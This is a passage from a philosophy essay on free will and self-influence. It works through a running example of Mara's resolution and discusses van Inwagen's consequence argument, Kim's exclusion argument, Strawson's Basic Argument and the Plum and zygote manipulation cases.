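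Only the fork involves bypassing, in which a cause produces an outcome without acting through the agent's beliefs, desires and deliberation. But the fork's direct arrow can stand for different things. If Mara's upbringing left her nauseated at the sight of cards, her deliberation made no difference. If it left her with principles that she thinks over again on Friday, its influence bypasses Sunday's resolution but still acts through her thinking. To show that her deliberation made no difference, you would have to rule out every route through it, not just the one through Sunday's resolution.

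The chain and the fork are equally deterministic, so determinism cannot be what makes a resolution idle, though many people seem to confuse the two. The model is a formal version of Chrysippus's answer to the Lazy Argument. If an arrow runs from the resolution to the refusal, the resolution makes a difference, whatever produced it. The model does not show whether actual resolutions have such an arrow, or how strong it is, because I included the arrow as an assumption.

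None of this affects the source claim. The resolution's effect (0.4) is larger than the upbringing's (0.24), but that does not show that Mara contributed more than her parents did. In a chain like this, the nearer cause always has at least as large an effect, because the earlier cause's effect is the nearer one's multiplied by a number no greater than one. In the deterministic version, both effects are exactly 1. Deleting the arrow into R does not make Mara the source either, because a coin or an experimenter then sets the resolution.

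### Van Inwagen's consequence argument

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument (1983) is the best-known argument that determinism leaves people without alternatives. He argues that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Since neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, he concludes that our acts would not be up to us either.

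The formal version, which Vihvelin sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses an operator N. "N p" means that p is true and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Van Inwagen proposes two rules for it:

- **Alpha:** if p is logically necessary, then N p.
- **Beta:** if N p, and N (if p then q), then N q.

Beta is called the transfer principle because it transfers the lack of choice from p to q. In van Inwagen's example, if no one has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and no one has a choice about whether all life ends if it does, then no one has a choice about whether all life ends.

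Let H describe the whole world at some time before there were any people, let L be the laws of nature, and let P be "Mara refuses on Friday". The argument then goes as follows, with □ for "it is logically necessary that":

1. □ (if H and L, then P). This is determinism.
2. □ (if H, then if L then P). This restates line 1.
3. N (if H, then if L then P), by Alpha.
4. N H, because no one has a choice about the remote past.
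5. N (if L then P), by Beta from lines 3 and 4.
6. N L, because no one has a choice about the laws.
7. N P, by Beta from lines 5 and 6.

So nobody, including Mara, has or ever had a choice about whether she refuses. Unlike the fatalist, van Inwagen doesn't infer "this must happen" from "this will happen". His argument depends almost entirely on Beta.

In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed that Beta fails. Together with Alpha, Beta implies that if no one has a choice about p and no one has a choice about q, then no one has a choice about "p and q". A fair coin that nobody tosses, though somebody could have, is a counterexample. No one has a choice about its not landing heads, since no one can make it land heads, and the same goes for tails. But anyone who could have tossed it had a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails.

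Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the definition. A truth is now "untouchable" if no one is or ever has been able to act in such a way that it *might* have been false. Tossing the coin might have produced heads, so "it doesn't land heads" is not untouchable, and the counterexample fails. Hausmann's *How to Make Beta Better* (2025) proves that Beta is valid on this reading, given a small part of the standard logic of "if it were" statements. The idea is that if p and "if p then q" would both still be true whatever anyone did, then so would q.

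The new definition has some odd results. If Bart the barber is shaving himself, he counts as able to act in such a way that 2 + 2 = 5 might be false, simply because he is able to shave and 2 + 2 = 5 is false. Hausmann thinks these oddities are harmless because the argument applies the notion only to truths.

Another repair replaces Beta with a weaker rule, on which lack of choice passes from p to q only when p logically entails q. This rule needs the premise that no one has a choice about "H and L" together, and the coin example suggests that we shouldn't assume this merely because no one has a choice about either separately. A different approach reads "able to render p false" as "able to do something such that p *would* be false". Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, finds that this reading conflicts with the coin example. Suppose Sally tosses the coin and it lands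 heads. On most standard logics, it is then true that if she tossed it, it would land heads, so on this reading she was able to make it land heads. But the coin example relied on her having no such ability, even when she tosses.

Van Inwagen's own repair makes the argument valid, so a compatibilist has to reject a premise. But the conclusion is only that Mara has no choice about refusing on Friday, and her resolution could still be what made her refuse. The argument matters to self-influence because, if sound, it also applies to Sunday, which means Mara had no choice about making the resolution either.

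### Would a different resolution break a law?

The test that separated the chain from the fork also looks suspicious. In that test, we ask what happens when someone with a cautious upbringing makes no resolution, but in the deterministic version R copies U, which rules out that combination. If we hold the past fixed and change the resolution anyway, it seems we must break a law of nature.

For actual experiments, this is a misunderstanding. "R copies U" is a regularity that holds as long as nothing interferes. An experimenter who distracts Mara on Sunday afternoon interferes with it without breaking any law of physics. The experimenter holds fixed only Mara's upbringing and whatever else in the model bears on Friday, not the entire past. If the experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to distract her, the toss may be as determined as everything else. Waegell, McQueen and Adlam (2023),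 in *The Generative Programs Framework*, make the general point that a model can treat a variable as an outside input even when we know processes elsewhere in the world fix its value.

In fact, nobody distracted Mara. If determinism is true, then had she not made the resolution, either the past or the laws would also have had to be different. Vihvelin explains that philosophers disagree about which. On David Lewis's theory, the past would have been the same until shortly before Sunday's decision, and the laws would have been very slightly different, just enough to let events diverge. On the rival theory, the laws would have been the same, and the past would have differed, perhaps only slightly, ever since the universe began. The causal claim requires only that Mara would have played without the resolution. Either theory allows this, provided that the differences leave her upbringing and last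 month's loss roughly as they were.

Lewis used the same materials against the consequence argument. He imagines an opponent who says that if he was able to raise his hand when he didn't, he must have been able to change the past or the laws, which is absurd. Lewis replies that this confuses two abilities:

- the ability to do something such that, if he did it, the past or the laws would have been different;
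- the ability to do something that would *cause* the past or the laws to be different.

Only the ability to cause such a difference is incredible, and compatibilists don't have to claim that people have it. For example, suppose Mara could have been at her sister's by eight, and that if she had been, the train would have been on time. Her arriving by eight would not have made the train run on time.

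Vihvelin thinks this defeats the charge of absurdity, but grants that the incompatibilist has a point. It is natural to think that people can do only what the actual past and laws leave room for, and on that view Mara could not have played. Similarly, we might well say that she couldn't have arrived by eight, given that the train was late. I don't see how causal graphs help settle this. They show what would have happened if R had been different, but not whether Mara was *able* to make it different.

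### Does the brain state leave the resolution anything to do?

Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument concerns how a mental state relates to the brain, not what caused it in the past. Mara's resolution exists as some pattern of activity and connections in her brain. When she refuses on Friday, her lips and tongue move, and physical events like these presumably have sufficient physical causes. Kim argues that if the brain pattern is enough to produce the refusal, the resolution seems to have nothing left to do. The argument would be just as troubling if the physical causes were only probabilistic.

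Christian List and Peter Menzies answered in 2009 by asking whether the thought or the brain state makes the difference. On their account, one thing causes another if the second occurs when the first is present and would not occur if the first were absent. If Mara's exact brain pattern had been absent, she would most likely have had a slightly different one that also amounted to the resolution, and she would still have refused. So the exact pattern fails the test. If the resolution had been absent, she would have played, so the resolution passes. In cases like this, the thought excludes the detailed brain state as the cause, which is the reverse of what Kim had in mind.

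The earlier numbers give the same result. If the chance of refusing is 0.7 under B1, B2 and every other pattern that amounts to the resolution, and 0.3 otherwise, the resolution screens off the exact pattern. In other cases the finer detail can matter, and how much it matters is an empirical question. For example, if a resolution made in panic fades by Wednesday and a calm one lasts, the finer description includes information that "she resolved" leaves out.

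*Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) offers some reason to think that brains discard a lot of detail. A neuron typically fires only if it receives enough input within a short period. If the input falls short, the charge dies away and leaves no trace. Many different arrangements of incoming signals therefore have the same result. The same seems to be true of populations of neurons, which respond to broad patterns in one another's activity.

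It is a little hard to believe that Mara's brain pattern did not cause her refusal, since a surgeon who removed it would have prevented the refusal. Woodward doesn't have to deny that it did, because he counts both the resolution and the pattern as causes. In his view, the exclusion argument requires an impossible test. To find out whether one drug works independently of another, you vary the first and hold the second fixed. But you can't vary the resolution while holding fixed everything in the brain that makes it up, just as you can't change the total of a bill without changing any item on it. The total has no effect of its own when every item is held fixed, but that doesn't show that it makes no difference to the person paying.

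Michael Baumgartner objected that Woodward's original definition ruled this reply out. Any intervention on the resolution also changes the brain, and the brain might count as a second route to the refusal, like the terrifying stories about debt. Woodward amended the definition so that changes in whatever makes up a variable don't count as a separate route. A follower of Kim may think this assumes what it was supposed to show. The amendment seems reasonable, though, because the terror could occur without the resolution, while the brain pattern that makes up the resolution could not.

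Kim could also say that by "cause" he means something stronger, namely whatever physically produces the effect. Woodward (2015) presents interventionism as a contribution to method, not a theory of what causation fundamentally is, so it cannot exclude the possibility that only things at the lowest level produce effects. But in that case, upbringings and bad losses produce nothing either. Potter and Mitchell observe that once you replace thoughts with neurons, it is hard to see why you should stop before quantum fields. The exclusion argument therefore doesn't support Skinner, who needs the environment to have the power that Mara's planning lacks.

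Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, make a much bolder claim than either reply. They hold that Mara, not her neurons, causes her willed actions. They base this on integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a maximum of a certain kind of causal power in the brain. That theory is highly contested, and List, Menzies and Woodward do not rely on it.

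### Three attempts to locate control in the agent

In *How Physics Makes Us Free* (2016), the philosopher Jenann Ismael argues that determinism does not put the remote past in control of our resolutions. Deterministic laws connect complete states of the universe in both directions, so Friday's complete state and the laws entail the state of the world in 1900 just as much as the reverse. The laws therefore don't show that the past forces later events to happen. Causes and control, in the ordinary sense, are found in smaller, open systems, where it makes sense to ask what an intervention would do. In such a system, a lifetime of information comes together in a person's deliberation before it affects what the body does. Ismael thinks self-government consists in this.

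This is a helpful correction to the picture of Mara as a billiard ball. It is less effective against van Inwagen, who said that nobody has a choice about the past, not that the past pushes us. Mara doesn't seem to gain a choice about the state of the world in 1900 just because the laws also determine earlier states from later ones. A defender of Ismael could say that the world in 1900 would have been different if Mara had played, without her causing the difference. But that is Lewis's distinction again, and incompatibilists who already rejected it have no new reason to accept it.

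The physicist Carlo Rovelli also thinks that basic physics contains no causes. In his *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), he traces causation to the thermodynamic gradient, the one-way tendency of energy to dissipate. This gradient gives a direction to our thinking about interventions and to deliberation, since deliberating is a physical process that dissipates energy. He attributes the openness of the future to the deliberating agent's perspective. While Mara is making up her mind, she cannot treat her decision as a given fact, so from her perspective Friday could still go more than one way.

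An incompatibilist will object that this openness reflects only what Mara doesn't know. A ticket-holder who hasn't heard the result of last night's lottery can also regard several outcomes as open, although the draw is over. The comparison is slightly unfair to Rovelli, because Friday's decision depends on Mara's deliberation, while the lottery result doesn't depend on what the ticket-holder thinks. But that dependence is already part of the causal claim, and Mara's perspective doesn't add the kind of alternative that van Inwagen wants.

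Potter and Mitchell, who work in genetics and neuroscience, want more than a perspective. They aim to show that a whole organism can be a cause, with nothing mysterious involved, and they list eight features that would together justify saying so:

- It keeps itself physically distinct from its surroundings.
- It persists through time.
- It is active on its own account and doesn't merely respond to stimuli.
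- Its parts are too integrated for any one of them to be running the rest.
- Its lowest-level physics does not fix what happens next.
- Its higher-level patterns can each take many different physical forms.
- Its history explains why it is set up as it is.
- Things are good or bad for it as a whole.

Their example of integration is a bacterium swimming towards food. Textbooks describe a neat pathway from a receptor to the tail that drives the bacterium. But the cell's metabolic state constantly modifies that pathway, so the same stimulus can lead to different behaviour. The pathway looks like the sole cause only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell steady.

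The weakest item is probably the one about low-level physics. Potter and Mitchell say that quantum mechanics shows, as an empirical fact, that the present state of a system doesn't determine the next. Vihvelin says this is still controversial. Potter and Mitchell also think higher-level causes require this indeterminacy, because complete low-level laws would leave no room for them. That is Kim's worry, and the replies to it work equally well in a deterministic world. In the chain where R copies U and F copies R, the resolution R makes all the difference to F, even though R was itself caused.

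Potter relies more on indeterminacy in his thesis, *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (2025). He argues that more than one action can be physically open to an agent who has enough control to choose between them, so the choice is neither predetermined nor a matter of luck. If he is right about the physics, he can avoid the consequence argument, which assumes determinism. He would still have to answer the worry about luck that van Inwagen raised by imagining history replayed.

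Event-causal theorists, who think that beliefs, desires and intentions cause our actions, may also wonder what their view is supposed to leave out. Potter and Mitchell say that such states belong to an agent and do nothing by themselves. But they also say that the whole set of an agent's states, fully integrated and with their history, "just is agent causation". An event-causal theorist could accept much of that as a description of their own view.

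Potter and Mitchell's treatment of history is more original. They distinguish what triggers an action from what structured the system to respond to the trigger in that way. The invitation triggers Mara's refusal, but only because evolution, her upbringing and her own past losses have given it a meaning for her. This is a good reason to credit the refusal to Mara rather than to the invitation or some circuit in her head, so it supports the agency claim. It also means that her power as a cause comes from a long process, most of which she had no part in. Potter and Mitchell acknowledge this. They say that agent causation is necessary for free will but not sufficient, because free will also requires some capacity to "want what you want".

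## Arguments that no caused agent is the ultimate source of its choices

In at least one sense, people can want what they want. Mara can wish that card games bored her, and she can work on herself until they do. Galen Strawson accepts this, but argues that it could never make her ultimately responsible for later turning down a game. He calls his reasoning the Basic Argument, and has restated it many times because he thinks the point is obvious and other philosophers underrate it.

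### One nature behind another

Ultimate responsibility, as Strawson uses the term, goes with basic desert, which source sceptics reject. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, illustrates it with heaven and hell. If people have this kind of responsibility, it at least makes sense to suppose that some of them could justly suffer for ever in hell. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, thinks talk of hell only causes confusion.

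The longest version of the argument, in Strawson's *The Bounds of Freedom* (2002), uses letters for a person's successive mental natures. Applied to Mara, it goes roughly like this:

1. Mara refuses on Friday because of the way she is on Friday. Call everything about her mind that leads her to refuse N.
2. So she is ultimately responsible for refusing only if she is ultimately responsible for N, at least in certain respects.
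3. She is ultimately responsible for N only if she intentionally brought it about that she has N. It isn't enough that her past behaviour happened to cause it. She must have consciously decided how to be, and succeeded.
4. To make that decision she must already have had a nature, M, because someone with no preferences at all cannot intend anything.
5. By the reasoning in step 2, she must be ultimately responsible for M as well. So she must have chosen M, in the light of a still earlier nature, L.
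6. The same goes for L, and so on backwards.

The series could stop only if Mara had once given herself a nature before she had one. Hartman explains that even a being with an infinite past could have made infinitely many choices about its own nature, and its responsibility would not have begun with any of them.

None of this implies that people can't change themselves, though Strawson suspects that North Americans exaggerate how far they can and that Europeans perhaps underestimate it. Suppose Mara spends a year learning to sit through a bad mood without looking for a game. Her earlier nature included a fear of debt and a stubborn streak, and her new nature includes some patience. Strawson argues that her earlier nature explains why she aimed at patience, why she pursued it as she did, and how far she got. The patience may then make further changes possible, such as learning to enjoy a quiet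 evening, which he explains in the same way. Mill conceded to the Owenite that the wish to change comes from outside, and Strawson thinks the method and the success do too.

The argument does not assume determinism, so proving determinism false would not answer it, though it would answer van Inwagen's. Strawson allows that a difficult effort to change might trigger undetermined events in the brain. But even if Mara's effort did so, how those events turned out would still be a matter of luck.

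### Does blame require a self-made self?

Most critics attack step 2. Strawson supports it mainly by saying that people already half believe it. He quotes Kant, who held that we can be held responsible for being good or evil only if we made ourselves so, and John Patten, a British education minister, who found it self-evident that each of us chooses while growing up whether to be good or bad. Most people have no such theory, but Strawson thinks they feel responsible for their characters much as if they had chosen them.

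Hartman replies that common sense also supports the opposite view. If two judges would both take a bribe but only one is offered one, people blame the judge who takes it more than the other. If two people pass a beggar and the one with the better upbringing stops to help, people give her credit, although she didn't choose her upbringing. In cases like these, people ordinarily accept that luck can affect what a person deserves. This is a good reply to an argument that rests on common sense, but it leaves a stalemate rather than showing that step 2 is false.

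Hartman also argues that step 2 was never part of common sense. People do believe that you are responsible only for what is within your control. They can easily mistake this for the far too strong view that nothing outside your control can make any difference to your responsibility. Mara could refuse on Friday only because no meteorite had destroyed the earth by then, and she had no control over that.

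Michael Istvan, who defends the Basic Argument, replies that Strawson's argument never required such total control. Step 2 requires only that Mara be responsible for the part of her mind that explains the refusal, which has nothing to do with meteorites. Hartman accepts this correction. Istvan also thinks it absurd to hold someone responsible for an act if nothing that contributed to it was up to them. This may be the best short case for step 2. However, Mara's resolution contributed to Friday's refusal, and in the everyday sense it was up to her. Istvan must mean that the resolution wasn't ultimately up to her, but his opponents deny that it had to be for her to be responsible.

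On Hartman's own view, a child becomes responsible gradually. When she is first able to recognise reasons and act on them, she is slightly responsible for what she does. Those acts help to form her character, so she becomes slightly responsible for her character too, and then more responsible for the acts that come from it. Bobzien's gradual reading of Epicurus is similar. Strawson would ask how the child could be responsible for the first of these acts, given that she chose neither her abilities nor her motives. Hartman answers that responsibility can arise from conditions for which nobody is responsible. Many things do arise from conditions that lack them, as when someone with no skill at chess becomes good at it. Strawson assumes in his regress argument that desert is unlike skill in this way, and it is hard to settle whether he is right.

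Hartman suspects that step 2 is attractive because people generalise from terrible cases. Susan Wolf described one in 1987. JoJo is the favourite son of a sadistic dictator, grows up admiring his father, and as an adult sends people to the torture chamber on a whim. He endorses what he does, so on Frankfurt's account he acts freely. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, since he had no power over the upbringing that made him like this. (Hartman mentions a study by David Faraci and David Shoemaker in which most people thought JoJo less blameworthy than usual but not blameless.)

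JoJo didn't create himself, but neither did anyone else, so this can't explain why he lacks responsibility and others have it. Wolf concluded that the difference is what she called sanity, which includes the ability to tell right from wrong. A cruel but sane person can notice the cruelty, see what is wrong with it and try to change. JoJo can reflect on his values, but his upbringing has damaged the judgment he would need to correct them. Wolf therefore requires that we be able to revise ourselves, rather than that we create ourselves, which is impossible.

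Wolf's proposal fits much better with what people worry about when they wonder whether someone could have turned out differently. It also makes self-influence central to responsibility, since revising yourself is a way of influencing yourself. But it has the same problem with Mara's brother as Mill's did. If Mara and her brother are both sane and only Mara revises herself, presumably some difference in their natures or their luck explains why. Wolf can say that having the power to revise yourself is enough for blame. Strawson will reply that it isn't enough for the kind of blame he means, and it's difficult to see what either could add to persuade the other.

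In *Two Sorts of Self-Creation*, Klemick argues that it wouldn't be good to create yourself from nothing. A self with no values or desires couldn't tell good choices from bad ones, so it could only pick its first values blindly. Klemick prefers a modest kind of self-shaping, in which people try to put their deepest concerns into words and act on some of them more than others. He found that none of his own loves and interests had become important to him without his actions contributing. Strawson can agree that self-creation wouldn't be good, because his claim is that desert requires it and that it is impossible. Klemick gives us a reason not to regret lacking it, but he doesn't answer the charge that nobody deserves blame.

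### The burning orphanage

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, makes a related argument in *The Ultimate Source* (2008). He imagines you standing outside a burning orphanage, afraid. After some agonising, you run in and carry out a toddler. You would have stayed outside if your parents had not once told you that people should help one another. He asks whether this means that your parents made the decision.

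Yudkowsky gives three reasons for saying no. First, if your parents had raised you differently, a different person would have been standing there. Second, if they had raised you differently and you had still ended up with exactly the same brain, you would still have run in, so their influence makes no further difference once your present state is fixed. Third, events have no single true cause. A large asteroid could have prevented President Kennedy's assassination by landing on the gunman, but nobody thinks this means the gunman didn't cause it. Your decision, your upbringing and natural selection can all be causes of the rescue.

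The first reason is weak, because in the ordinary sense you would still have been you with a worse character. The other two are sound and support the causal claim, but they don't refute the Basic Argument. Step 1 attributes Friday's refusal entirely to Mara's own present nature, and Strawson never says that her parents decided for her or that an act has only one cause. He then asks whether she is responsible for that nature, and screening off doesn't show that she is.

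Yudkowsky and Strawson agree that self-creation is impossible. Yudkowsky describes the control an author has over a character. He can make his character Brennan braver or stupider, and he decides everything that happens to Brennan. Having that control over yourself would not make you the ultimate source of what you do, because the author also has a past, which explains why he wanted to write that story. To be an ultimate source, you would need what Yudkowsky calls Author* control, borrowing from a paper he could no longer find. You would have to write your whole life without that life having influenced you first. Even a time machine wouldn't make this possible. A time traveler named Jane could go back, build herself out of atoms and supervise her own childhood, but she would already have her character when she did so, and nothing she did would explain why the loop existed at all.

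They interpret this differently. Yudkowsky sees no reason to interpret the feeling of free choice as the feeling of being an ultimate source and then call it an illusion. He says the feeling occurs when he believes that he could carry out any of several actions, doesn't yet know which he will take, and is still judging them by his own emotions and morals. Usually all of that is true, so the feeling is usually accurate. Strawson thinks this leaves something out, because the choice between the cake and Oxfam feels to him like one that would make him ultimately responsible for whatever he did. Introspection isn't a good way to settle the disagreement, since the two men seem to be reporting different things.

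Kment (2017), in *Free Will and Ultimate Explanation*, also traces the sense that freedom is impossible to an excessive demand, namely that a free agent must be part of the ultimate explanation of what they do. In his view, this demand uses a sense of "ultimate explanation" in which nothing can be part of the ultimate explanation of anything. If he is right, people are no worse off in this respect than anything else. A sceptic could reply that this comparison does not justify punishing people, since nobody proposes to punish anything else.

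### Two proposals for a starting point

Robert Kane tries to stop the regress without requiring people to create themselves from nothing. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he argues that people partly form their characters through rare, difficult choices that he calls self-forming actions. In his example, a businesswoman hurrying to a meeting important to her career sees somebody attack a stranger in an alley. She wants both to help and to reach the meeting. Kane supposes that this conflict makes her brain more sensitive to tiny undetermined events in her neurons, so that nothing settles the outcome in advance. In later work he adds that she is trying to help and trying to carry on at the same time. Whichever effort succeeds, she has done something she was trying to do, for her own reasons. The choice also strengthens one side of her character, which can help make her later choices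 her own.

Kane denies that chance must take away responsibility. If a man slams his arm down on his wife's glass table, meaning to break it, he is responsible for breaking it even if undetermined events in his nerves might have made the blow too weak.

The example is less helpful than it looks because the man was making one effort, which chance could only spoil, while the businesswoman is making two, and chance seems to settle which of them succeeds. A twin with the same life, thoughts and efforts up to the last moment could hurry on to the meeting instead, and nothing about either woman would explain the difference. Kane has a good case that each of them acted on purpose, which supports the agency claim, but it is hard to believe that the one who stopped deserves credit the other lacks. A Strawsonian can add that neither woman chose her two competing motives. Strawson lists Kane as someone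 who accepts step 2 and claims to satisfy it. Hartman finds this classification very doubtful, because Kane denies that every free action needs an earlier free action behind it.

The other proposal is agent causation. Potter and Mitchell use this phrase for the combined working of all an agent's states, but in the traditional theory Mara herself causes her decision, and no set of events or states in her does. Her nature gives her reasons on both sides and may incline her towards one, but she has a power of decision that her nature doesn't control. If so, she could be responsible for refusing without being responsible for N, and step 2 would be false. Derk Pereboom, a sceptic, grants that agents with such a power could be responsible, but he doubts, given what we know of physics, that there are any.

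In *The Bounds of Freedom*, Strawson asks why this deciding self decides as it does. The self must also have a nature, which he calls N*. If it decides because of N*, the regress starts again. If nothing about it explains the decision, the case is like van Inwagen's replays, in which Mara's power of decision is the same every time.

Defenders of agent causation say that Mara exercises control in every replay because she herself causes the decision each time. They think it is a mistake to look for something further that makes her exercise that control one way rather than the other. Her causing the decision does distinguish it from a twitch, but it doesn't explain why she refused when she could equally have played, and anyone who thinks desert depends on that explanation will still call her refusal luck. Istvan argues that existing agent-causal theories do not escape the Basic Argument.

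Strawson (2026), in *Freedom and Commitment*, considers an idea he finds in Kant, that we may be free partly because we can't help believing that we are. A belief normally can't help make itself true, but Strawson imagines a prize draw at a fête in which you win only if your ticket has a prime number and you believe that you have won. He admits that this doesn't look very promising as an account of radical freedom, and says that nothing else does either.

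### Professor Plum and a goddess with a plan

Arguments from manipulation approach the question from another direction. They begin with an agent whom somebody else has altered or designed, and who nevertheless thinks things over and acts on the result. In Pereboom's version, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for selfish reasons, and does so. Pereboom stipulates that Plum always meets the conditions for free action that various compatibilists have proposed. The killing flows from Plum's character, and he wants to be moved by the desire that moves him. He would have responded to some reasons for sparing her. He can understand moral reasons and regulate his behaviour by them. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out four cases:

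- **Case 1.** Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. They know that this will ensure that he decides to kill White, and without it he would have spared her.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They don't interfere after that.
- **Case 3.** Nobody programmed Plum, but rigorous training at home and in his community gave him the same selfish habits.
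- **Case 4.** Plum is an ordinary person in a world where determinism is true, and he kills White for selfish reasons.

Most people who hear Case 1 say that Plum isn't responsible. Pereboom then claims that no difference between neighbouring cases could explain why Plum would be responsible in one and not the other. If so, Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

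Alfred Mele's zygote argument is based on a single imagined case. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and knows enough about it to predict what any arrangement of atoms will lead to. She wants a certain theft to happen in thirty years, so she assembles a zygote that will grow into a man who commits it. In the version that Tierney and Glick discuss in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, the man is called Manny. At thirty he finds a wallet containing $500 and the owner's ID. He sees good reasons both to return it and to keep the money. He thinks about it for a while and keeps the money.

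Danny's life is the same in every detail, including the wallet, but his parents conceived him in the usual way and nobody planned anything. If Manny isn't responsible, and the two men don't differ in any way that matters, then Danny isn't responsible either, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic universe.

Manny is a better test than Plum in Case 1 because nobody ever tampers with his thinking. Manny also has whatever abilities Danny has to resist temptation, train himself or make plans.

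These arguments are framed around determinism, but similar cases also cause trouble for libertarians. In *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (2024), De Marco and Cyr describe a kind woman called Paru who dislikes her twin neighbours, Peter and Pecker. Manipulators give her a killer's values overnight. The next day it is undetermined whether she will kill Peter, kill Pecker or lose consciousness, and she kills Peter. She had alternatives, yet she still seems not to be responsible. An undetermined version of the zygote case is much harder to construct. De Marco and Cyr know of only one detailed attempt, and they think it is difficult to make such an agent meet the usual libertarian conditions and still seem blameless.

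### How compatibilists answer

Some compatibilists accept that all these agents are responsible. Frankfurt thought that responsibility depends on what goes on in a person's head around the time of the act, however it got there. Many people find that hard to believe about Plum in Case 1. Michael McKenna therefore suggests reading Pereboom's cases in the opposite order. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that the ordinary Plum of Case 4 is responsible, and so should suspend judgment. If neighbouring cases don't differ, the same person should suspend judgment about Case 1 too. McKenna adds that new parents and religious converts sometimes undergo sudden, radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and we don't usually excuse what they do afterwards.

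Pereboom's claim about neighbouring cases lets us reason in either direction, so McKenna's move is legitimate. We then have to decide which verdict to trust more. Most of us react more firmly to the button case than to determinism, but we have had no practice at judging people manipulated in this way, and McKenna thinks our reactions to cases so far from ordinary life may be unreliable.

The reaction to manipulation may also be partly a reaction to the manipulator. Patrick Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic world knowing that a man in it will commit murder for selfish reasons. It would be outrageous for God to blame the man, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that the man isn't blameworthy. Matt King objects that if this were the explanation, nobody could properly blame the man, but there seems to be something especially wrong with God's doing so. King thinks God's part in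 the crime is a better explanation, and it leaves open whether the victim's family may blame the murderer.

A second reply is that agents are responsible only if they have the right kind of history. Mele compares two killers. Chuck tortured animals when he was young, had mixed feelings about it, and deliberately trained himself out of them. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth until last night, when a team of psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's while she slept. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she finds that it fits all her values, and she kills him. Many people blame Chuck but not Sally, although their minds are now very similar.

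Chuck differs from Sally because he used his own capacities to become what he is, while her new values bypassed hers. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* gives examples of these capacities, such as the ability to assess, endorse and sustain your own values. On this reply, self-influence can make a person more responsible, and the reply applies equally if nobody planned the change. If a freak electromagnetic storm had altered Sally's brain, she still wouldn't have used those capacities to form her new values. De Marco argues that such cases give defenders of the history reply no reason to appeal to the manipulator's intentions instead.

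The history reply doesn't help with Manny, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass, and he later acquired his values in the same way as Danny. Those who use the reply to answer Sally's case need a different answer to the zygote case, and many accept that Manny is responsible.

A third reply is that a manipulator differs from an ordinary cause. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias developed this reply in 2017 using the idea of an intervention. They grant that Diana's plan and Manny's decision both caused the theft, but they reserve "causal source" for whichever cause has the most dependable connection with the outcome. According to Tierney and Glick, Deery and Nahmias compare connections in two ways. The first is how widely the cause could vary, with the circumstances held fixed, while you could still predict the outcome. The second is how widely the circumstances could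 vary while the connection still held.

Manny's decision to keep the money would have led to the theft in rain or snow, but not if a police officer had suddenly appeared. Diana's connection with the theft is stronger because she intends it and would have planned for the officer, so she is its causal source. No event in the distant past has such a strong connection with Danny's theft, so Danny's own decision is its causal source. Deery and Nahmias conclude that Danny can be responsible for his theft in a way that Manny can't.

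This explains well why it is wrong to think of the past as a kind of manipulator, but Tierney and Glick doubt that it gives a workable account of responsibility, because the two comparisons can disagree. A mafia boss hires an assassin, who decides to poison the victim on Thursday. The assassin could have chosen many other methods and days, and each choice would have made a predictable difference to the murder. The boss could decide little more than whether to hire someone, and whom. So the assassin does better on the first comparison. But by hiring him the boss gave him a reason to kill that would persist through many changes in circumstances, so the boss does better on the second. Tierney and Glick argue that any rule for breaking the tie either gives the wrong verdict about who is responsible or ruins the reply to the zygote argument.

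It also seems odd for Manny's guilt to depend on how carefully Diana planned. Suppose she had assembled the same zygote on a whim, with no theft in mind. Deery and Nahmias would say that Manny can be responsible, although his brain, his upbringing and his thoughts about the wallet are exactly the same. It makes sense for Diana's blame to depend on her intentions, but it is harder to see why Manny's should. In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias (2023) also question whether Diana is possible, since determinism doesn't imply that anyone could make the perfect predictions she needs, at least in a world with laws of nature like ours. That may be right, but the case was only meant to test a principle, and a slightly fallible Diana might test it nearly as well.

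Buckareff defends a version of this reply that applies only to Case 1. He compares Case 1 to one in which a scientist reads your intention to raise your arm and produces the movement for you. It isn't clear that you raised your arm, because what your body did was wholly up to the scientist. Buckareff argues that Plum likewise fails to exercise intentional agency in Case 1, so the agency claim is false of him and Pereboom can't use him as a model for ordinary people. This breaks the link between Cases 1 and 2, but Manny's case doesn't depend on that link.

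### Self-influence in a designed life

Suppose Diana designed Mara so that Mara would turn down a card game on a certain Friday. Mara still loses money, worries about it and makes a resolution on Sunday. Her life is exactly like that of an undesigned Mara, so if the resolution makes a difference in the undesigned life, it makes the same difference in hers. Tierney and Glick make the corresponding point about Manny, who would have returned the wallet if he had decided to. Diana's plan for him to steal it is compatible with this, because the plan works through his thinking. She could not have brought about the theft by creating someone whose decisions had no effect on what he did.

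Suppose that in Case 1, Plum had spent the past year trying to become less selfish. If the button's effect is strong enough to override whatever he achieved, his efforts make no difference to his decision about White, and he has lost some self-influence as well as any claim to be an ultimate source. In Case 4, a year of trying might have saved White's life. This difference may be one reason Case 1 is so disturbing, and it is a reason to be careful about applying the verdict on one case to the other.

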